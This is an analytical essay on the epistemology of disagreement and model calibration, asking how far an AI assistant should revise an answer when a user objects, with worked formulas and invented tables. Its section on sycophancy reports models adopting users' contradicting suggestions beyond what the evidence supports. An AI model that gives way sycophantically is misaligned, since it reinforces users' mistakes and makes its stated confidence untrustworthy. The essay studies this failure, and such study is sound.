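# Calibration and how far an AI assistant should give way to a user who disagrees

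## The basic ideas of conciliation and calibration

The epistemology of disagreement is the study of how someone should change a belief on learning that another person holds a different one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Disagreement* (2018), philosophers took the subject up as a group only in this century, and their examples concern people, such as jurors, doctors and friends splitting a bill. AI assistants built on large language models face the same situation whenever a user says an answer is wrong. Whether the assistant should give way depends on how likely it is to be right compared with the user, and so partly on how well it can judge its own reliability. This is why calibration matters, meaning the agreement between how confident a source is and how often it is right.

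Suppose a user asks an assistant which of two rivers, A or B, is longer. Exactly one answer is right. The assistant answers A, with 90% confidence. The user, who already had a view before asking, sincerely replies that it is B but gives no argument or source. The assistant has learned only that this person independently reached the other answer. How confident in A should it be now?

### Disagreement between peers

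Philosophers describe confidence with credences, which are degrees of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone who leans neither way has a credence of 0.5. The assistant's credence in A is 0.9, and since one of the two options must be right, its credence in B is 0.1. The numbers are a little artificial, but without them it is hard to say what a compromise would be. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, imagines an atheist who meets an agnostic. If the only possible attitudes are belief, disbelief and suspended judgement, there is no halfway point between them. If their credences that God exists are 0.1 and 0.5, the halfway point is 0.3.

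How far to move depends on who the other person is. An adult need not rethink geology because a child places Hell at the centre of the earth, and an amateur should usually listen to a specialist. Most of the literature concerns the case in between, the epistemic peer. In the sense that Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gave the term, a peer on some question is a person whom you judge equally likely to be right about it, supposing that the two of you disagree. (Others define peers by equal intelligence, evidence and freedom from bias.)

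Two people who seem equally likely to judge a question correctly may not seem equally likely to be right supposing that they disagree, and Elga's definition of a peer depends on the second comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is very confident that global warming is happening and thinks that Taylor is just as likely to judge the question correctly. If Taylor turned out to deny it, this person would still put the chance that Taylor was the mistaken one above 95%, so Taylor is not a peer in Elga's sense. By contrast, two students are peers if they have checked all the homework problems on which their answers differed and found that each was right 40% of the time and both were wrong in the remaining 20%. In the river case somebody has to be right, so two peers would each have a 50% chance of being right.

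Conciliationism is the view that learning of a peer's disagreement should move one's credence towards the peer's. Its best-known example comes from Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*. Two friends mentally calculate each diner's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have done this many times, they usually agree, and when they differ each has been right as often as the other. Neither is tired or has drunk more wine tonight. Christensen thinks that the friend with $43 should become less confident of it and more confident of $45, until the two figures have roughly equal credence. The compromise is between their degrees of belief, so neither should conclude that the share is $44. The view is attractive because people respond imperfectly to their evidence, and a peer's disagreement is a readily available warning that one may have made a mistake.

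The equal weight view is the form of conciliationism on which a peer's verdict counts as much as one's own. If one person is 0.7 confident in a claim and a peer is 0.3 confident, both should move to 0.5. Defenders of the view compare people with thermometers. If two equally reliable ones read 72 and 75, it would be odd to trust the first because it happens to be in your hand. Elga adds an argument about what follows if the view is false. Suppose two friends judge a long series of horse races without ever hearing the results, and one of them is 70% confident of being right each time they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, she will expect to have been right in about seventy and will conclude that she is the better judge, though she has learned only what each of them thought. This is absurd, as Elga says, but only if she had no reason at the start to think herself better, and an AI assistant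 may well have such a reason.

On the steadfast view, a person may sometimes keep their credence after a peer disagrees. The view is most appealing on hard, contested questions. Thoughtful people disagree about nearly everything in politics and philosophy, and if every disagreement moved their credences towards the middle, nobody would have any convictions left. Elga, who rejects the steadfast view, calls this the problem of spinelessness. He replies that people rarely count their opponents in such disputes as peers, because they think those opponents are also wrong about all the related questions.

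Philosophers have also defended steadfastness in other ways. Peter van Inwagen appeals to insight that a person has but cannot pass on, though the other side may have such insight too. In earlier work, Kelly held that how far each party should move depends on whose original opinion better fits the evidence, on the grounds that one person's mistake shouldn't count against another's correct reading. This view is somewhat plausible as a description of ideal rationality, but it is hard for the assistant to use, because a correct estimate of 90% looks the same to it as a mistaken one when it answers.

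Philosophers still disagree about the conciliatory view. Justin defends it in *More Hope for Conciliationism* (2025), after citing one critic who has published an "obituary" for it and another who sees "no hope" for it. Kelly describes a spectrum of positions, from giving a peer's opinion equal weight to giving it none. The debate matters less to the river case than one might expect, because on nearly all of these positions the assistant still has to know how good a judge the user is and how good a judge it is itself.

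### Calibration and discrimination

The dinner companion is a peer because of their track record. Christensen also describes two forecasters who put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%, and who count as peers because their past forecasts have scored equally well. An assistant can also have a track record, which its developers build by asking it questions with known answers and recording its confidence in each reply.

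They have to be careful about which confidence they note. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's confidence before it works on a question from its confidence afterwards. The first is an estimate of the chance that the model will solve the question, and the second is an estimate of the chance that the answer it gave is right. The 90% in the river case is of the second kind, because it applies to the answer A.

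A source is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Here is an invented record of 100 answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 90% | 50 | 42 | 84% | 0.06 |
| All | 100 | 75 | 75% | |

This model is calibrated at 60% and overconfident above that. The expected calibration error (ECE) turns the gaps into one number. It is their average, with each group weighted by its share of the answers:

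ECE = 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.06

So the stated confidence differs from the accuracy by six percentage points on average. Real models produce many different confidence figures, so evaluators group the answers by confidence into bins of equal width before doing the same calculation. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains this procedure step by step.

The Brier score needs no groups. For each answer, take the stated probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong) and square the difference; the score is the mean of these squares, and lower is better. A right answer at 90% adds only 0.01 to the total, while a wrong one adds 0.81. For the model in the table:

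- 60% group: 12 × 0.16 + 8 × 0.36 = 4.8
- 80% group: 21 × 0.04 + 9 × 0.64 = 6.6
- 90% group: 42 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.81 = 6.9

The total is 18.3, so the Brier score over 100 answers is 0.183. A model that put 50% on every answer would score 0.25, however many it got right.

A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Suppose another model gets the same 75 questions right and the same 25 wrong, but attaches 75% confidence to every answer. Its ECE is zero, because all its answers fall into one group and 75% of them are right. But it lacks discrimination, the power of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains AUROC as the probability that a randomly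 chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. If ties count as half, the model in the table scores 0.64 and the constant model scores 0.5.

The constant model has the better ECE (0 against 0.06), although it is plainly less useful. The Brier score slightly favours the other model (0.183 against 0.188). Finlay and colleagues warn against relying on ECE alone for this reason. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the same criticism in technical terms, saying that ECE is not a proper scoring rule. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster does best by reporting its honest probabilities in each case.

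A model can also discriminate perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If it attached 99% to each right answer and 95% to each wrong one, and a quarter of its answers were wrong, it would be badly overconfident. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) shows with a single pair of answers that neither property implies the other. Bad calibration is easier to repair than bad discrimination, at least on questions like those in the record. Reading "80%" in the table as 70% and "90%" as 84% lowers the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.178. The AUROC stays at 0.64 because the answers keep their order. Relabelling can't improve the constant model's discrimination, because that model gives every answer the same confidence.

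For an assistant facing an objection, discrimination matters at least as much as calibration, because the user disputes one particular answer and the assistant needs some indication of whether it belongs with the 75 or the 25. Even a good AUROC can overstate how well a model makes this distinction. *Calibration Is Not Enough* reports a simulation in which a confidence estimator that tracks how hard each question is, but ignores the answer, achieves a perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.83. In the river case, such an estimator would also have given 90% if the assistant had answered B, so that figure could hardly count in favour of A over B.

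### Where the weights come from

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user more than the evidence warrants. This tendency reinforces users' mistakes, but an assistant that gives way too rarely sticks to its own mistakes even after a user has caught them.

The harm from giving way too easily can build up over a conversation. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that even an ideal Bayesian reasoner, given data selected to fit its current hypothesis, grows more confident without getting any closer to the truth. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) calls the opposite failure stubbornness and scores it separately, counting the cases in which a model keeps its original answer although the context supports a different one.

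Pushing against either failure, giving way too easily or too rarely, tends to bring on the other. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models factual questions together with a suggestion that contradicted the model's own answer. The suggestion was correct for half of the questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a source described as trustworthy, while the rates for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%. Opus gave way to users much less often than Sonnet, but it also rarely accepted suggestions from the trustworthy source. Shapira and colleagues also argue that whether a change of answer is warranted depends on the support available at the time, not on which answer later proves correct. By that standard, an assistant can give way to a user who turns out to be wrong without being sycophantic,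 provided that it had good reason to trust the user.

The river case does not say whether the assistant has good reason to trust the user. Suppose the user is as sure of B as the assistant is of A, so that the user's credence in A is 0.1. The simplest way to combine the two opinions is a weighted average, and the result depends on the weights. With equal weights, the assistant ends at 0.5 and favours neither answer. If it gives its own opinion three times the weight of the user's, it ends at 0.7 and still favours A. If it gives the user's opinion three times the weight of its own, it ends at 0.3 and should switch to B.

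Elga separates the question of how far to defer to a given advisor's judgement from the question of what to do with the advisor's opinion once that is decided. His rule, which ties the new credence to a prior estimate of who would be right, addresses the second question. On the first, he has "no substantive answer to offer here", because judging the abilities of dentists, forecasters and gossipy neighbours is a huge subject that varies from one domain to the next.

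An assistant has to decide how far to give way during the conversation, often knowing almost nothing about the user. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such "unknown" cases as plausibly no different from disagreements between peers. That seems reasonable when two neighbours argue about next year's property tax and each knows equally little about the other. The assistant's situation is less symmetrical, because its developers may have thousands of its scored answers and none from the user. Its own confidence estimates may also be miscalibrated, or may do a poor job of separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A rule for weighing the two opinions needs weights, and it is unclear where the assistant should get them.

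## What a conciliatory rule asks the assistant to estimate

In the river case, the assistant answered A with 90% confidence, and the user answered B without giving reasons. Elga's rule for such cases is that when you learn that an advisor disagrees with you, your probability that you are right should equal your prior probability of being right, conditional on whatever you have learned about the circumstances of the disagreement. In one of his examples, you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather. Before judging some claim, you would have said that if the two of you disagreed about it on a hot day, there was an 80% chance that she would be wrong. If the day is hot and you do disagree, you should be 80% confident that she is wrong, even if you think she is generally as good a judge as you are.

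### What "prior" means

Elga uses "prior" in a non-temporal sense. Your prior opinion is the one that remains when you set aside your own reasoning about the disputed question and what you know of your friend's reasoning. It doesn't have to be an opinion you held earlier, because you may have thought the question through years before you met the friend, when you had no opinion of her abilities. An assistant is often in this position, since it may have answered before the user revealed anything about themselves. Elga compares this to asking someone what they think of Jennifer Lopez apart from what the tabloids say, which makes sense even if the person never had an opinion of her that the tabloids hadn't influenced. In the river case, the assistant would set aside whatever it has retained about the lengths of A and B, but it could still use its record on geography questions and anything it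 knows about the user.

If the assistant could count its own case for A as one of the circumstances, it would be judging the dispute by the reasoning in dispute. Elga avoids this by requiring a fairly coarse description of the circumstances. When two friends get different answers to a multiplication problem, the circumstances can include how much scratch paper and coffee each had, how confident each was before hearing the other's answer, and whether the problem involves carrying many 1s, but not the working itself. Without this restriction, he notes, the rule would only require people to update on all their new information.

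Elga discusses a variant of Christensen's restaurant bill that looks like a counterexample to the rule. You calculate that each person's share of a modest dinner is $28, while your friend, who is as good at arithmetic as you are, gets $280. The rule seems to require you to think her answer just as likely to be right, which is absurd. Elga replies that the absurdity of her answer is one of the circumstances the rule takes into account. Before doing the sum, you would have expected to be right in a disagreement where her answer struck you as insane, so the rule favours $28. But suppose you also learn that $28 strikes her as insane, and that in past standoffs of this kind each of you has had to concede about half the time. Then the rule puts your chance of being right back at 50%.

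This reply seems right to me only because an answer about a dinner bill that seems absurd is usually wrong. An assistant that gives the user's answer almost no probability can take that into account too, but how much weight this deserves depends on how often such answers have turned out to be wrong. If half of the answers it dismisses turn out to be correct, it has no reason to favour its own.

The rule also covers advisors who are not peers. Elga calls an advisor your superior if you think she is more than 50% likely to be right supposing that you disagree, and your inferior if you think she is less than 50% likely to be. The same person may be your peer in arithmetic and your inferior on euthanasia. So although Elga calls the rule the equal weight view, following it doesn't in general mean averaging two people's opinions. If a friend has been wrong often enough about related issues, her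 disagreement should even make you more confident.

Elga explains how to use an advisor's opinion once you have estimated how good a judge she is, but not how to make the estimate. The rule doesn't require the estimate to be accurate either. He assumes only that you count your friend as a peer, since misleading evidence can make it reasonable to take a wise advisor for a fool. An assistant could therefore follow the rule faithfully while badly misjudging its users' abilities. The omission matters little for old friends, who may have a good idea of each other's abilities, but for an assistant that has just met a stranger, making the estimate is most of the problem.

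### A formula for disagreements

The most direct way to find the number would be to collect past disputes between the assistant and similar users, settle them, and count how often the assistant was right. Without such a collection, one can start from two separate probabilities: p, that the assistant's answer is right, and u, that the user's answer is right.

Suppose p is 0.9 and u is 0.7, and that their errors are independent, so that learning whether one of them was right would not change the other's chances. If both answer 1,000 questions with two options each, the expected results are:

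| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 630 | 270 |
| Assistant wrong | 70 | 30 |

With only two options, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. They disagree on the other 340 questions, and the assistant is right on 270 of those, or 79%. In general:

P(assistant right | disagreement) = p(1 − u) / [p(1 − u) + (1 − p)u]

So if the user says the answer is B without giving a reason, the assistant should lower its confidence in A from 0.9 to 0.79. It should still answer A, but with about twice as much doubt as before.

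The formula is simpler in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p, written logit p, is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is zero at 0.5, positive above that and negative below. The assistant's log-odds of being right after the disagreement are:

logit p − logit u = 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35

Converting 1.35 back to a probability gives 0.79 again. On this scale, an objection from a given user subtracts the same amount however confident the assistant was. An objection from a user who guesses (u = 0.5) subtracts nothing. If u equals p, the result is zero, which means a credence of 0.5, as it should be between peers. If u is greater than p, the assistant should switch to B. A user who is right only 30% of the time has negative log-odds, and subtracting a negative number is adding, so that user's disagreement raises the assistant's credence from 0.9 to 0.95.

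Independence is a strong assumption, because some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose the assistant and the user are each as accurate as before, but both are wrong on 60 of the 1,000 questions instead of 30. Then the assistant alone is right on 240 and the user alone on 40. The assistant is right in 86% of the disagreements, so using the formula would make it concede too much. In the extreme case, the user knows only things that the assistant also knows, and every disagreement is the user's mistake. The assistant would concede too little if the user tends to know what it doesn't, as someone who lives beside river B might. Elga's rule doesn't need independence, because the probability it uses is conditional on disagreement.

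Many questions have more than two possible answers. Suppose the user had asked for the longest river in some country. The assistant and the user may now also disagree in the 30 cases where both are wrong. If their wrong answers never coincide, they disagree in all 30, which makes 370 disagreements in total. The probabilities are then 0.73 that the assistant is right, 0.19 that the user is right, and 0.08 that neither is. The odds still favor the assistant over the user by 27 to 7, but both are less likely to be right than with two options, because now both can be wrong when they disagree. If wrong answers sometimes coincide, perhaps because of a popular misconception, the probabilities fall between these and the two-option ones.

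"Neither" is unlikely here only because both parties are accurate. If the assistant is right 40% of the time and the user 30%, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.32 that the assistant is right, 0.20 that the user is, and 0.48 that neither is. The assistant is the better judge, but it would be foolish to insist on an answer that is probably wrong.

### From stated confidence to a probability of being right

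In the river case the assistant reports 90% confidence. Elga counts how confident each party was after working out an answer, but before learning that the other disagreed, among the circumstances of a disagreement. So the assistant may take its 90% into account, but only as a fact about the dispute, like the amount of coffee. For p, it needs the share of its answers at 90% confidence that turn out to be right. If it is calibrated, that share is 90%, and it can use its reported confidence as p. In the invented record from the previous section the share was 84%, so p for that model would be 0.84.

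The model in that record was right on 75% of its answers overall, and it might seem enough to use 0.75 in every dispute. But the rule makes the probability conditional on the circumstances, and the stated confidence is one of them. Suppose this model disagrees with users who are right 70% of the time on two-option questions:

| Stated confidence | Share right (p) | Chance the model is right after a disagreement |
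|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.84 | 0.69 |

It should give way on answers it gave with 60% confidence, treat disputes over those at 80% as ties, and keep its answer at 90%. The other invented model, which put 75% on everything, would have a 0.56 chance of being right in every dispute and would never give way to these users. It lacks discrimination, so it can't tell which disputes it should concede.

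The assistant also has to use the confidence it had before the challenge. Its confidence afterwards may already reflect the user's objection, so subtracting logit u from it could count the objection twice.

The same reasoning applies to the user. If the user writes "I'm certain it's B", that certainty is another circumstance, and u should be the share of people who are right when they say such things about such questions. The assistant doesn't need to know how reliable this particular person is. Suppose that half of the users who would send such a message are right 90% of the time and the other half 50%. If the assistant can't tell the two groups apart and is equally accurate with both, it can put the average of 0.7 into the formula and get the correct answer. But it still needs that average, which it can't get from its own record.

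### Averaging two credences

So far the user has only named an answer. A user might instead report a credence, say 0.3 in A and therefore 0.7 in B. Kuan (2020), in *Beyond linear conciliation*, compares three ways of combining such credences. With 0.9 from the assistant and 0.3 from the user, they give different results:

| Rule | What it does | New credence in A |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | averages the probabilities | 0.60 |
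| Geometric | averages the log-odds | 0.66 |
| Bayesian product | adds the log-odds | 0.79 |

The description of the geometric rule holds for two options and equal weights. Applying the product rule directly means multiplying the two credences in A to get 0.27, multiplying the two in B to get 0.07, and rescaling the products to sum to 1. This is the same arithmetic as the disagreement formula, with the user's credence in B in place of u. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) defends the product rule as a shortcut for full Bayesian updating and traces it to an article on testimony that George Boole published in 1857.

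The shortcut is exact only if the assistant treats a report of 0.3 as evidence that favours B by 7 to 3. If A and B are equally likely to begin with, this is correct when users who report 0.3 turn out to be wrong about B three times in ten, so the user has to be calibrated too. Easwaran and colleagues caution that a person's degree of belief in a claim is not in general the same as their reliability when they assert it.

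The product rule also differs from averaging when people agree. Easwaran and colleagues use an example of Christensen's, in which two equally qualified doctors independently settle on the same dosage of a drug, one with a credence of 0.97 and the other with 0.96. Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less confident on hearing that her colleague agrees. The product rule takes both doctors to 0.998, which is plausible because they are very unlikely to have both made such a bad mistake separately. However, if two people have read the same weather forecast and each is 80% confident of rain, the product rule gives 94%, which is clearly too high because there was only one forecast. Averaging leaves them at 80%. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes the product method as in effect adding the other person's evidence to your own, so the method counts any evidence you share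 twice. The assistant should therefore be wary of 0.79 if the user's opinion comes from an encyclopedia article that was also in its training data.

Linear averaging has problems of its own when there are more than two opinions, because the result can depend on the order in which they are averaged. In an example of Kuan's, a historian called Albert is 0.9 confident that a certain barber was Jack the Ripper, while his colleagues Bridget and Claire have credences of 0.1 and 0.7. If Albert averages his credence with Claire's and then averages the result with Bridget's, he ends at 0.45. If he starts with Bridget, he ends at 0.6, so the order determines whether he thinks the barber was probably the murderer. The product rule gives 0.7 in either order. Kuan doesn't think any one rule is best everywhere, and suggests choosing among them according to the kind of disagreement.

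Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, find that an equal weight rule is surprisingly hard even to state. They list conditions that such a rule might meet and show that simple averaging fails some of them. In their main example, two people disagree about a pair of claims. One thinks the first claim is 30% likely and that, if it is true, the second is 33% likely. The other puts these probabilities at 80% and 69%. If they learn that the first claim is true and then average their probabilities, they end up 51% confident of the second. If they average all their probabilities before learning that the first claim is true, they end up 59% confident, because averaging early gives more influence to the person who thought the first claim likely.

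Jehle and Fitelson then consider rules that split the difference only approximately. Some of these are consistent with Bayesian updating, but under them the two people can't always end at the same credence and also move equally far to reach it. A defender of equal weight therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters more, and Jehle and Fitelson leave that choice open.

Philosophers have written so much about equal weight that it is a little odd they didn't settle this earlier. Easwaran and colleagues blame the standard examples, in which one person is as confident of a claim as the other is of its negation. In such a case, with credences of 0.7 and 0.3, the linear, geometric and product rules all give 0.5. Elga's own rule uses a conditional probability and doesn't require averaging. Jehle and Fitelson take some of its defenders to intend it as equivalent to ordinary Bayesian updating.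 If it is, the problem with the order of learning does not arise.

### Could the assistant simply split the difference?

Because u is difficult to estimate, a developer might prefer that the assistant always move halfway toward the user's view. This would need no data about users and would look fair.

A fixed 50–50 weight assumes that the assistant and the user are equally reliable. Under Elga's rule, treating every flat contradiction as a tie is justified only if the assistant should expect to be right in half of those disputes. The fixed weight assumes the same odds whether the user is a ten-year-old or a hydrologist.

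When the user reports a credence, the assumption is harder to see, but we can work it out from the disagreement formula. Averaging 0.9 and 0.3 gives 0.60. With p still at 0.9, the formula gives 0.60 only if u is 0.86, so the assistant would be treating the user as right 86% of the time when the user claimed only 70%. Averaging looks even stranger if the user has no idea and reports 0.5. The assistant's credence then falls from 0.9 to 0.7, as if someone who is right 79% of the time had said B. (This assumes independent errors. If the user had studied the same evidence and couldn't decide, that might be some reason for doubt.) An assistant that never moves also makes an assumption, since under the formula it treats every user as right half the time.

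Nissan-Rozen and Spectre, in *A Pragmatic Argument against Equal Weighting*, object to every fixed weight in linear averaging, not just one half. The weight should express how competent you think the other person is, and they propose a test of whether it does. In the test, a rational person who wants what you want could decide for you whether to accept a bet, using their own credences. If you think this person is at least as competent as you are, you should be willing to let them decide if you receive a small sure payment for doing so. If you think they are less competent, you shouldn't pay anything to have them decide. They prove that fixed weights fail this test, because even if you give the other person less weight than yourself, there is always some bet on which you would pay to have them decide.

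They conclude that an opinion's influence should depend on what the opinion turns out to be, and suggest that it should probably shrink as the gap between the two credences grows. This fits the $280 dinner but fits the product rule less well, because under that rule a more extreme credence moves the assistant further. I doubt either pattern holds in general. A user who puts the chance of A at 1% may be a hydrologist or a crank, and the assistant can't tell how much weight to give that confidence without knowing how often people who express it are right.

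Splitting the difference is easier to defend as a default when the assistant has no idea whether it or the user is more likely to be right. In that case, 0.5 is a reasonable starting estimate, but the assistant should revise it once it learns anything about how reliable either of them is.

### When a ranking is enough

A rough estimate is enough if the assistant just has to choose between A and B, because it only needs to know whether p is greater than u. With p at 0.9, it should choose A whether the user is right 50% of the time or 88%. But its credence in A should be 0.9 in the first case and 0.55 in the second. The difference matters if it has to tell the user how sure it is, or if a mistake would be serious. Suppose it should act on A only when it is at least 80% confident, and should otherwise look the answer up. It can then act after an objection from a user who is guessing, but not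 after one from a user who is right 70% of the time, which lowers its credence to 0.79.

AUROC measures only how well the assistant ranks its own answers against one another, so a good score doesn't show that it can rank itself against the user. Suppose the earlier model, which put 99% on its right answers and 95% on its wrong ones, took those figures at face value. In every dispute with a user who is right 70% of the time, it would rank itself above the user, even when its answer was wrong. To compare itself with the user, the assistant needs both reliabilities on the same scale, so even a choice between A and B can depend on calibration. On open questions it may also need the magnitudes, because a ranking of the two parties can't show when both are probably wrong.

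## How miscalibrated confidence changes the outcome

The disagreement formula has two inputs, the chance p that the assistant is right and the chance u that the user is, and a mistake in either one changes the result. In the river case, the assistant reports 90% confidence in A, and the user is right 70% of the time. If the assistant uses 0.9 for p, its credence in A after the disagreement is 0.79. But if only 80% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, its credence should be 0.63. If only 70% are right, it is no more reliable than the user, and its credence should be 0.50.

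The same arithmetic covers larger errors and errors in the other direction. The user is right 70% of the time in every row:

| Stated confidence | True share right | Credence it computes | Correct credence | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.79 | keeps A, correctly |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 | keeps A, but is too sure |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.50 | keeps A in what is really a tie |
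| 90% | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.39 | keeps A when it should switch |
| 60% | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.79 | switches to B when it should keep A |

In the second row, the assistant still picks the likelier answer, but it misleads the user by implying that it is wrong in about one such dispute in five, when it is wrong in more than one in three. In the fourth row, it picks the wrong side, because the user is the better judge.

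The underconfident assistant in the last row loses the most right answers of any in the table, although underconfidence can look like the safer fault because it resembles modesty. In the 340 disputes that the previous section counted over 1,000 questions, this assistant would be right 270 times, but it gives way every time and ends up with 70 right answers instead of 270. The overconfident assistant in the fourth row loses half as many. It disagrees with the user 460 times and is right 180 times, so it loses 100 right answers by standing firm. In general, siding with the worse judge loses an average of the difference between p and u for every question asked, which is 0.2 in the last row and 0.1 in the fourth. An error that merely reverses a near tie therefore loses few right answers.

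### How an error passes through the formula

When a user objects, the assistant subtracts logit u from logit p, so any error in logit p carries over in full to the result on the log-odds scale. An assistant that reports 90% when it should report 80% overstates logit p by 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81. If logit u is 0.85, the assistant computes 1.35 after the objection instead of 0.54, so its result is still 0.81 too high. The error is the same size whether the user is more or less reliable, because subtracting logit u moves the correct and mistaken figures by the same amount.

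Measured in probabilities, the assistant's overconfidence even seems to grow, from 10 percentage points before the dispute to 16 after it. A given step in log-odds changes a probability most when it is near 0.5, and an objection from a competent user moves the assistant's confidence toward that value. If the user were right 90% of the time, the 10-point error would grow to 19 points, because the assistant would put its chance of being right at 0.5 when it was only 0.31.

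An error about the user has the same effect with the opposite sign, so equal errors about both parties cancel. Suppose the assistant is right 80% of the time and the user 70%, but the assistant overstates both by 0.81 in log-odds, putting itself at 90% and the user at 84%. The formula still gives 0.63, which is correct. Equal errors in percentage points cancel only roughly, since figures of 90% and 80% would give 0.69. The result depends on the difference between the two log-odds, which an assistant can get right while misjudging both itself and the user.

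Errors in the assistant's estimates of its own accuracy and the user's are likely to cancel when they have a common cause. If the assistant mistakes a hard question for an easy one, it will probably overrate both itself and the user. But errors in opposite directions add up. If the assistant put its own accuracy at 90% and assumed the user was guessing, it would stay 90% confident in its answer after the user disagreed, when it should drop to 63%.

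If an assistant overestimates both its own reliability and the user's, the errors can cancel and leave the odds between their two answers correct. But on an open question both answers may be wrong, and the assistant will underestimate that chance. Suppose the true reliabilities are 80% and 70%, and the wrong answers never coincide. Then neither party is right in 14% of disagreements. An assistant that believed the reliabilities were 90% and 84% would rank the two answers correctly but put that figure at 7%, so it would be too slow to suspect that both were wrong.

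### Answers that users challenge

Calibration is usually measured across all of an assistant's answers. But the assistant only has to decide whether to give way when a user disputes an answer, and disputed answers are not a random sample, because people are more likely to object to a mistake.

Imagine a model that gives 1,000 answers, each with 90% confidence, and gets 900 of them right. It is perfectly calibrated. Users challenge 10% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, which makes 90 challenges to right answers and 60 to wrong ones. The model is right in only 60% of the challenged cases. Among the 850 answers that nobody disputes, it is right 95% of the time. Its calibration record would look the same if users behaved quite differently:

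| Right answers challenged | Wrong answers challenged | Share of challenged answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 30% | 60% | 82% |
| 10% | 60% | 60% |
| 5% | 60% | 43% |

Only the ratio between the two rates matters. If users object to right and wrong answers equally often, an objection carries no information, and the model should stay at 90%. If they are twelve times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one, as in the last row, the model should usually give way.

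The 60% in the third row already includes the effect of the challenge, so the assistant should not use it as p in the disagreement formula. If it did, the formula would deduct again for the objection of a user who is right 70% of the time. The assistant would arrive at 0.39 and concede, even though it is right in most of these disputes. It can either start from 0.9 and let the formula account for the objection, or take the answer directly from a record of challenged cases.

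Starting from 0.9 works only if u is the accuracy of the people who object. In the third row, a challenge is six times as likely when the answer is wrong as when it is right, so it reduces the odds that the model is right from 9:1 to 3:2, a probability of 0.60. The formula gives the same result for a user who is right six times out of seven (86%). The general public might be right only 70% of the time if everyone had to answer, but people who don't know which river is longer mostly keep quiet, and those who do speak up are better informed. An assistant that used 70% would arrive at 0.79 when it should be at 0.60.

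The model in this example also lacks discrimination, since it is 90% confident of everything. Compare it with a second model that gets the same number of questions right. This one puts 95% on 800 answers, of which 760 are right, and 70% on the other 200, of which 140 are right. It is perfectly calibrated too. If users challenge its right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the disputes look like this:

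| Model | Stated confidence | Challenged and right | Challenged and wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 90% | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| Discriminating | 95% | 76 | 24 | 76% |
| Discriminating | 70% | 14 | 36 | 28% |

If each question has two options, the constant model does best by keeping all 150 disputed answers, of which 90 are right. The second model can keep the answers it gave at 95% and concede those it gave at 70%, which leaves it with 112 right answers, 76 from those it kept and 36 from those it conceded. The extra 22 come entirely from its confidence being lower on the more doubtful answers. Under the formula, the constant model concedes every answer to a user who is right more than 90% of the time and none to any other user.

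### Equal weight compared with staying put

An assistant that doubts its own estimates might prefer a simple policy, either averaging its credence with the user's or ignoring the objection. Lam (2010), in *Calibrated Probabilities and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, asked which policy makes people more reliable when they learn that an equally reliable person has reached a different credence from the same evidence and arguments. He published the full comparison in 2013.

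Lam finds that whether people do better to follow the equal weight rule or keep their original views depends on how one measures reliability. If reliability means calibration, peers are easy to find, and people who follow the rule generally become less reliable than those who keep their views. If it means a good Brier score, peers are much harder to find, but following the rule always makes people more reliable.

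A small example shows how both results can hold. Two people judge 1,000 claims, half of which are true. Each is always 80% confident of their verdict, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 640 claims and both wrong on 40, and they disagree on the remaining 320. When they disagree, averaging takes them to 50%, which is correct. When they agree, averaging leaves them at 80%, although their shared verdict is right 94% of the time. Adding the log-odds, as in the product rule, does better than either of the policies that Lam compares:

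| Policy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one's own credence | 0 | 0.160 |
| Average the two credences | 0.096 | 0.131 |
| Add the log-odds | 0 | 0.118 |

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, show that any weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if more than one of them has nonzero weight. They recommend recalibrating the average with a curve fitted to the data. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the forecasting literature, notes that the pooled forecast may become underconfident as the individual forecasts diverge.

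If two people have credences a and b in a claim, the squared error of their average equals the average of their squared errors minus ((a − b)/2)². Two people with equal Brier scores therefore both improve by averaging, unless their credences never differ. In the example, averaging lowers the score of 0.160 by 0.029.

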